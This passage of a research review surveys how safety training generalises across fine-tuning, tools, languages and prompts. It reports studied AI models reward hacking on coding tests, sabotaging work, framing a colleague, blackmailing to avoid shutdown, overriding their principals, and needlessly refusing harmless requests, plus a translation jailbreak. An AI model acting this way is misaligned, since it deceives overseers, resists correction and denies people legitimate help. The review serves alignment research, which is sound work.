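$$L=\ell(T)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

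Gradient projection changes the training step instead of the loss. If $g_T$ and $g_A$ are the gradients on the two datasets, it uses

$$g_T^{\perp}=g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A$$

which is at right angles to $g_A$, so that a small step leaves the loss on the proxy data unchanged. For example, with $g_A=(1,-1)$, a task gradient of $(1,2)$ becomes $(1.5,1.5)$. So does a task gradient of $(2,1)$, although that step would have lowered the proxy loss. Projection removes helpful side effects along with harmful ones.

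The other methods included a penalty on changes to internal activations, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and two ways of restricting the adapter's parameters.

Every method lost some task performance in exchange for alignment. Mixing did not prevent the broad misalignment, because the model learned to do well on the proxy examples without staying aligned elsewhere. Raising $\lambda$ enough to prevent the misalignment also hurt task performance. The KL penalty gave the best trade-off, beating the more elaborate methods.

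One reader objected that this gap should not exist. If the proxy answers come from the original model, training on them should have much the same effect as a KL penalty. The mathematics supports this for the KL divergence taken in the other direction:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-H(p_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on answers sampled from the original model. The second term is the entropy of the original model's answers, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. The reader also asked how harmless answers could make a model less aligned.

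One of the researchers replied that the answers had not come from the original model. Mixing therefore taught the model the dataset's style, while the KL penalty kept it close to its earlier behaviour. The dataset's "preferred" answers were also only better than the alternatives they were paired with, and some were not very aligned. The researcher agreed that repeating the test with the model's own answers would be valuable. Without that test, the comparison shows that the KL penalty works better than mixing when the proxy answers are poor, but it doesn't show that this holds when they are good.

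### Protection fades with distance

The same researchers built a second test in which the training data contained nothing harmful. They trained Gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at the arithmetic, including related problems it had not practised. It also became *sycophantic*, confirming users' wrong answers even to problems it solved correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice.

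The researchers used proxy data in which the assistant corrects a user who names the wrong capital city. Proxy data tended to protect only closely related subjects. Only corrections about common divisors helped with sycophancy about common divisors. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact ranking of the methods in this test is uncertain.

In a toy experiment that made the pattern easier to see, the researchers taught the same model to assign a colour to a point on a plane, given a word from one of seven categories. They then swapped the colours assigned to words about positive emotions and trained the model only on those words. Its accuracy on every other category fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored the old colours for that word but did little for the rest. With five words from one category, accuracy also improved in categories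 that had no words in the training data. A small set of alignment examples can therefore look effective when the developer tests the model on similar prompts, even though the rest of the model's behaviour has changed.

### Defences for companies that offer fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers needs a defence it can apply to any data. Kaczér and colleagues tested several on four datasets of 6,000 harmful examples each: insecure code, and subtly bad advice on law, medicine and security. Their KL penalty, discussed in the first section, applies to the customer's own data. They also tested:

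- LDIFS, which penalises changes to the model's internal activations on the customer's data.
- Persona vectors, which add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the parameters have less reason to move that way themselves.
- Inoculation prompting, which has a similar aim but adds the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts.
- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless instructions and answers amounting to 5% of the customer's data.

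For interleaving, the researchers also developed a way to choose the most useful examples. Let $\ell_{\text{mis}}$ be the average loss of several misaligned models on an answer and $\ell_{\text{al}}$ the loss of an aligned model. The score is

$$s=\frac{\ell_{\text{mis}}-\ell_{\text{al}}}{\ell_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

with a small $\varepsilon$ to stop very low losses from dominating. An answer with losses of 3.0 and 1.5 scores about 1, while one with losses of 1.6 and 1.5 scores about 0.07. The misaligned models came from the other three domains, to imitate a company that has not seen the customer's data before. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

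The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets. The middle column shows whether the model still learned what the customer's data taught.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Harmful answers within the domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the customer's data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
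| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, answers from the original model | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty nearly halved the narrow behaviour, whereas the penalty on other subjects in the earlier experiment did not. This makes sense because here the penalty discourages the answers the model is supposed to learn. A developer who wants to keep a change narrow would do better to measure the KL divergence outside the domain.

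Interleaving selected examples gave the best overall result, but interleaving random ones gave most of the same benefit. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, with each figure based on single training runs. Using the original model's answers made little difference to misalignment, so the source of the answers may matter less than their quality and variety.

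These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier failures of mixing. Here 5% of harmless data was enough, but in the experiment with diluted medical advice, five good examples for every bad one were not enough. The interleaved data covered a wide range of ordinary requests, which may explain part of the difference. The general questions can also miss harm that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

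Persona vectors seriously hurt performance on harmless tasks. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the "evil" vector added, accuracy ended at 66.0%, or 38.3% when the vector was stronger. With the KL penalty it still reached 87.7%, and interleaving did not reduce it. However, the persona vector gave the highest score, 48.8%, on the Faroese questions from the first section.

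### Tokens that every prompt shares

Chat systems put each message into a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The *piggyback hypothesis*, proposed in June 2026, is that these tokens carry a trained behaviour outside its domain. They appear in every prompt, so a behaviour that training attaches to them will appear whatever the prompt is about.

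Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide evidence for this kind of mechanism. They trained models under 15 *system prompts*, the instructions that come before a user's message, and tested whether behaviours trained under one prompt also appeared under others. A Llama model trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 60.1% of its answers with that prompt and in 50.5% with other prompts.

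To find where the behaviour was stored, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations at certain tokens with those of the model before training. When a behaviour had spread widely, restoring the activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn tended to remove more of it than restoring those at the system prompt. The reverse was true when the behaviour had stayed narrow. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the researchers tested only two of their four behaviours this way.

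The researchers explain the pattern by a *default persona*, the model's usual character, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. A behaviour should spread further if the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default. Across 120 trained models, the distance between the two personas, measured in the activations before training, predicted how narrow the behaviour would be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Reducing the distance also made the behaviour less narrow. After the researchers trained a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, the gap between its rates of reward hacking under the training prompt and under other prompts fell from 18.5 percentage points to zero.

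The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to train under one system prompt and apply a KL penalty with the prompt removed. The table shows how often models cheated on programming tests after fine-tuning on examples of cheating. In the *replay* rows, the researchers mixed in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt.

| Model | Method | Cheating, training prompt | Cheating, other prompts |
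|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | KL penalty | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Replay | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL penalty | 86.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Replay | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Replay did as well as the KL penalty, which supports the reader's objection to the seven-method comparison. Mixing in answers sampled from the original model is nearly equivalent to applying the penalty.

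In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating even under the training prompt, from 49.8% to 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happened because the model rarely tried to cheat and so had little chance to earn a reward for it. An ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt also stopped the cheating, but accuracy rose from 38.0% to only 40.7%, compared with 44.2% under the new penalty. The new penalty may allow more improvement in accuracy, but the 3.5-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs.

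These experiments concern one behaviour spreading from one system prompt to others. In emergent misalignment, the behaviour also becomes much broader, so that training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise dictators. The shared tokens may explain only why the behaviour reaches other prompts, not why it broadens. *TAME* (2026) instead examines the tokens in the training responses to find which ones cause the broad harm.

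### Does continual learning preserve safety?

Continual learning offers a different way to see the problem. Safety training is the first task, the customer's data are the second, and the loss of safety is ordinary forgetting. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several established methods on this basis. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) adds

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

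to the loss, where $F_i$ estimates how much parameter $i$ mattered for the safety training. *Learning without forgetting* (LwF) keeps the model's last internal activations on the customer's data close to those of the safe model. A-GEM stores safety examples and projects the gradient as above, but only when the step would raise the loss on them. *Dark experience replay* (DER) also stores the safe model's raw output scores on those examples and trains the new model to match them.

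The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on school mathematics. In the middle columns, 10% of the data were harmful.

| Method | Harmful responses, clean data | Harmful responses, 10% harmful data | Needless refusals, 10% harmful data | Mathematics score, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | not tested | not tested | 23.8% |
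| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | not tested | 22.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 14.4% | 22.0% |

Methods that stored safety examples did best on clean data. Projection was much weaker when the data contained harmful examples, probably because the two gradients then conflict directly. LwF's rates of harmful responses are identical with clean and harmful data on all three tasks in the study. This may be a copying error, so LwF may not be the best compromise, as it appears to be. With 20% harmful data, its rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. LwF compares the models only on the customer's data, so it has no safety examples to use.

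DER combines stored prompts with copying the old model, and these can have quite different effects. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested them separately and together in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two models on code, then German summaries, then science questions. Into each task they mixed the same 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes paired with answers. One version was trained on the supplied responses, another was trained only to match the original model's output scores, and a third did both.

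| Training | Mistral: harmful responses | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama 3: harmful responses | Llama 3: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Supplied responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

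Matching the original model mostly preserved its level of safety, which was high for Llama 3 and low for Mistral. The supplied refusals made both models far safer, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a harder test, Mistral's needless refusals rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice these differences in safety and refusals.

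The order of the tasks also mattered. Without any defence, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses rose to only 10.4% after training on science questions as the first task, but averaged 47.7% after sequences that ended with science questions. A safety test after one round of fine-tuning may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of the same data in a later round.

The study also weakens the case for protecting the refusal direction, which is the aim of the ProCon method described earlier. In Mistral, matching the original model kept that direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity 0.976) but left harmful responses at 46.7%. Training on refusals lowered the similarity to 0.718 and harmful responses to 1.0%. In Llama 3, removing the model's current refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after matching but only 6% after training on refusals, so the model trained on refusals must have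 learned to refuse in some other way.

Developers can also choose which examples to use. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) preserved safety better by dropping the task examples with the largest gradients. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selected which safety examples to add, and found that clear refusals from a wide range of categories helped most. Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals from their mix for coherence, but they were trying to prevent misaligned answers to ordinary questions, where a refusal is rarely the right response.

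## Does safety training reach the situations that were left out?

Developers want some behaviours, such as refusal and honesty, to spread to situations missing from the training data. Much of the recent evidence on whether they do concerns the step from chat to *agentic* use, in which a model calls tools to send emails, move money or edit files. Unlike a chat model, an agent has to choose whether to call a tool as well as what to say, and the call can do harm before anyone reads the reply.

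### Refusing in words and refusing to act

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matching versions of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was for plain chat, and the others were for a model with tools that could, for example, place a trade or change a student's grade. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for instance by leaving out a required approval or asking for protected patient data.

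Alibaba's Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289. The table gives the same comparison for all five models, and its last two columns show how the result changed with the system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a refused request | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
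| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how often it made unsafe tool calls. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often, but among the requests each refused, Qwen made unsafe calls more than twice as often. Command R7B looks safest partly because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

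The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. But *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models with tools committed violations even on the same prompts they refused in text. The gap can also be much smaller. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read both images and text, tools raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

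Gupta and colleagues also found that weaker activation along the refusal direction described earlier predicted unsafe calls in all five models. Restoring the activation to its level in chat prevented 90% of unsafe calls by Gemma but only 13% to 34% of those by the other models. It did so mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Refusing in words and refusing to act seem to depend partly on the same mechanism.

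These comparisons don't show how much chat training helped, because the models might have made even more unsafe calls without it. To test this directly, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small models a tool that fetches a web page, then asked them to use a particular page for something harmful. In about a third of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing in the same turn.

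The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with answers. None of the examples involved a tool. After training, the share of harmful requests on which the model called the tool fell from 70% to 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes-3 and from 90% to 28% in Mistral-Nemo. These three models still used the tool on about 95% or more of harmless requests.

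In the other four models, the same training damaged tool use. Two stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, one produced repeated fragments of tool calls, and one used the tool on only 81% of harmless requests. A drop in harmful calls therefore shows that refusal has transferred only if the model can still use its tools. Each model had only one training run, so the three successes show that transfer is possible but don't establish how often to expect it.

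### When other training teaches the opposite

No other training in that experiment worked against the chat refusals. In practice, a company also trains its model on agentic tasks, some of which may reward bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training with chat prompts. It behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned in agentic ones. Adding agentic prompts to the safety training reduced the misalignment in agentic tests. Preventing the cheating or using inoculation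 prompting also reduced misalignment.

This resembles the earlier example of a router that misses every harmful prompt in one dialect. The safety training covered chat, the coding tasks rewarded cheating, and the model could easily tell the two settings apart. It could therefore do well on both kinds of training by behaving well only in chat.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the first part of this result with public models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters on programming contests that they had made easy to cheat on. Most of the models learned to cheat, but broad misalignment appeared only in some runs and on some tests. The differences from Anthropic's results were:

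- The two GPT-OSS models, released by OpenAI, did not learn to cheat when they had only read documents about the cheats. They did learn when the prompt described them.
- Reading those documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's model had shown no such change.
- Most of the misalignment came from one or two tests. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the general questions that Betley and colleagues used to discover emergent misalignment.

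The model in that last result had received no separate safety training on chat, yet it looked almost harmless on general questions and much worse in a scenario with something to gain. Some of the gap between chat and agentic tests may therefore come from the tests themselves, because a scenario gives a model more opportunity to misbehave than a question does. The replication did not include the chat-only safety training, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's finding about scope.

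Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less broad misalignment. Their two models discovered cheats on their own in a wide range of coding tasks and used some of them on new tasks, but scored about the same on tests of general misalignment as before. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make both models broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about cheating may lead a model to treat it as a single trait belonging to a malicious character. If so, the amount of harm that safety training has to undo depends on the documents the model was trained on beforehand.

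### Teaching the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training data. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat.

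The researchers first trained the model on the missing situation. They generated thousands of scenarios like the test, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept only transcripts where the model behaved well. This had surprisingly little effect. They then had the model answer such scenarios again with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained why more often in the new ones.

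In the last dataset, which was entirely different from the test, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should act without human approval more often. The model declines to choose the threshold for acting without approval, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says the decision should involve the people responsible for the grid.

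The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned actions in three scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
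| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data were 28 times as efficient as the large set of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on them also did better on a broad automated assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

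The benefit of the advice data came from what the answers said. In the last stage of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that stage, the conversations were still about ethics and had the same format, but the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

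The advice data were also closer to the test than they appear. To generate them, Kutasov and colleagues began with a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action in the model's own interests) and asked for the principles in the constitution relevant to it. The dilemmas therefore raised many of the same issues as the test, but with a human facing them. The experiment shows that the right reasons can carry over from advice to action when a developer already knows which reasons are missing, but a developer can't choose data this way for a failure they haven't yet discovered.

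A team at Google DeepMind found similar transfer in June 2026. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice conversations and tested it in longer conversations and agentic tasks that put it under pressure to break rules. It improved on all four alignment tests, slightly on some and substantially on others, with little sign of lost ability. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to Claude.

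Kutasov and colleagues also took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts without changing the request. The tools were never useful for the request. Misalignment in the agentic tests fell faster than it did with plain chat. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction, but small but significant in their results. Because they added the tools and the new system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show that unused tools help by themselves.

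### Does the model fall back on its pretraining?

Kutasov and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap. During pretraining, a model reads many stories about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on people. Safety training teaches it to act as Claude in the situations the training data covers. In a situation very different from those, it may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue as a typical fictional AI would.

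Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the prompt was not called Claude. This suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character, much as other behaviours become tied to a system prompt. The rate was still high when the AI was called Claude, so losing the character can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

The researchers also trained a base model, before chat fine-tuning, on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was designed around the test scenarios, yet the misalignment rate fell significantly. Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, plus stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that changing a model's expectations can change its behaviour as an agent, but they don't establish that bad expectations caused the original failures,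 since stories about good behaviour could help whatever the cause.

The researchers also considered whether the problem arose because the safety training, or training for skills such as coding, had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. They argue against both explanations partly because alignment improved during later reinforcement learning. But those runs used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they can't rule out that training for other skills caused the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had shown that this could happen when coding tasks reward cheating.

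OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that expectations formed in pretraining reach very far. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. They then trained both models, and a third that had been trained on neither set, to reason about mathematics, code and other subjects, with no safety training.

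The three models ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents they were trained on. But the choice of documents made little difference on most of the chat tests, and all three models had about the same average scores on the agentic tests. On a test of sustained concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs even scored higher than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

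This is evidence against the idea that a model simply copies the AIs it has read about. But it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result as directly as it seems to. OpenAI tried only one kind of document, and the good documents did have an advantage on one test, blackmail, which is the behaviour Kutasov and colleagues were trying to explain. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which alignment did not improve during the reasoning training.

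Several ways of widening the safety data reduced Claude 4's failure, which is good evidence that thin coverage caused much of it. The claim that pretraining expectations shape the model's behavior in situations the safety data left out is plausible for dramatic scenarios like blackmail, but has much less support for ordinary agentic work.

### The same examples after different documents

If training examples don't settle how a model will behave in new situations, earlier training may determine how it generalises from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordable things, and the other by an attachment to American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as preferring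 cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The same method produced the large drops in harmful agentic behaviour reported earlier. The fine-tuning examples in those experiments were single-turn chats, and neither the documents alone nor the chats alone came close to this result. Adding the documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60. With enough examples that included reasoning, however, one of the two models showed almost no misalignment even without the documents. Explanations may be most valuable when good examples are scarce.

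Explaining the rules also changed how models used them. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a specification with the same five rules. With the rules alone, one model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such effects can be fragile. Their models assigned ships to trading routes in an invented world. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters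 that had been trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents supporting the charter. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a chat test would have missed the change.

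Another experiment tested whether training a model to follow some rules also led it to follow others. The charter had seven rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five. The model followed the other two 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% of the time otherwise. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, at 37% versus 26%. Replacing documents that showed dispatchers following those two rules with general descriptions of the rules made the benefit smaller still.

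Inferring a missing rule from other rules is harder than the transfer in *Teaching Claude Why*, which is from advising on a dilemma to acting in one. Advice and action can depend on the same principle, but a model may learn little about one rule for assigning ships from another. A developer can reasonably hope that a well-explained rule against deception will carry over from chat to email. Leaving out a rule and expecting the model to infer it from the others is much riskier.

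Later training can also erase the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), documents meant to shape a model's values lost their advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Anthropic's documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction. In Baines and colleagues' ambiguous shipping task, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model was fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8 when it was trained with reinforcement learning. One model that reasoned before choosing sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheaper crew.

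### From one language to another

Transfer between languages is simpler to test, because the request and the right response stay the same and only the wording changes. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), Li, Yong and Bach trained models in English to prefer harmless continuations of a text to toxic ones. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Transfer was stronger between languages when the model represented translations of the same sentence in similar ways.

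Refusals can still fail in languages that are rare in the training data. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try several of these languages succeeded on 79%. GPT-4 is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. Together, though, the two results suggest that safety training carries over to another language when the model recognises that two sentences mean the same thing. Nawal and colleagues worked only in English, so it is unclear whether refusals learned in English chat would stop a harmful tool call requested in Zulu.

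### Choosing what to put in scope

A developer with a limited budget could choose safety examples that resemble the expected use, examples that explain the reasons for good behaviour, or examples from many different contexts. No study cited here compares all three using the same amount and quality of data.

Surface similarity is the weakest predictor of whether safety training will carry over to situations it left out. Training on 30 million tokens that closely resembled Anthropic's test lowered misalignment by only 7 percentage points, while training on 3 million tokens of advice that looked quite different lowered it by about 21. But surface differences still matter. Adding tools or changing the language can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and training on a small set of alignment examples often works only for closely related subjects.

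The best evidence is for training on reasons that apply across situations. Such reasons improved results in Anthropic's experiments on both test-like scenarios and advice, and Google DeepMind's advice data also helped on unfamiliar tasks. Better writing may explain part of the improvement, because the answers with better reasons were also generated or revised more carefully. None of these studies compared the examples' gradients, as the first section's formula would suggest doing, so it is unknown whether explanations work by making those gradients more alike.

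Variety has a smaller measured benefit, but it takes little effort to add and protects against situations the developer has not thought of. A sensible scope would therefore consist mainly of well-explained examples, with some in every format the model will use, including tool calls and long conversations. It should demonstrate each rule at least once and include ordinary requests where the rule does not apply. When Google DeepMind's team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, every example looked reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the request was "What is 1+1?".

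The developer should also keep some kinds of situation out of training and use them only for testing, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Otherwise a good score may mean only that the model has learned the test. The held-out situations need to differ from the training situations in more than subject. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, after training on hackable tasks, took harmful actions to earn reward but behaved well in tests without a clear grader. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for failures in new simulated workplaces after Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail problem. Models from several companies, including newer Claude models, still sometimes overrode the people they worked for.

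## Can clean test results hide bad behaviour tied to particular cues?

A fine-tuned model can answer every standard test question well and still give harmful answers to similar questions in a different format. This conditional misalignment can arise without an attacker planting a trigger, either from ordinary training data or from some of the methods developers use to prevent broad misalignment.

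### How a model learns an exception

Suppose a fifth of the training examples are programming requests with harmful answers, and the rest are ordinary questions with good answers. As in the earlier example of the dialect the router missed, the loss is lowest if the model behaves harmfully only on programming requests. If every example were harmful, a model could fit them equally well by always behaving harmfully. Adding good examples therefore improves behaviour on most prompts but also favours a model that ties the harm to code.

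Bad behaviour tied to a cue can extend to prompts that only partly resemble the harmful training data. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ with $s=b+wc$, where $c$ measures how closely the prompt resembles the harmful examples, from 0 to 1. Training on good examples lowers $b$, and training on harmful ones raises both $b$ and $w$. If training ends at $b=-6$ and $w=10$, the probability is 0.2% for an unrelated prompt, 27% for one halfway between, and 98% for one just like the harmful examples. A test made up of ordinary questions would measure only the 0.2% rate.

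Applying a constraint to only part of the training data can teach a model an exception in the same way. The constrained examples often come from their own dataset, with its own length, layout and tone, so format predicts where the constraint applies as reliably as content does. If every refusal example is a short chat question, a model that refuses harmful requests only when they are short chat questions fits the data perfectly.

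Models pick up such accidental patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because the request contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Murray and colleagues traced several such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to patterns in particular parts of those data.

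### Poisonous recipes and insecure code

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether harmless data removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. They had GPT-4.1 write recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish dishes. To test the models, they wrote sea-related versions of the eight general questions that Betley and colleagues had used to discover emergent misalignment.

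The table gives three of the eight pairs for GPT-4o, with 20% fish dishes in the training data.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-related version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly / in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party / a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip / a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

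None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the harm spread well beyond poisoned food but stayed tied to sea-related topics. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so that test would not have exposed the problem either.

In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless data that looked nothing alike. The harmful data was the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study, and the harmless data was ordinary chat requests with helpful answers. They then asked the model the eight general questions with and without a system prompt telling it to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. A Python string is just text in quotation marks, so the prompt resembles the coding data without asking for anything harmful.

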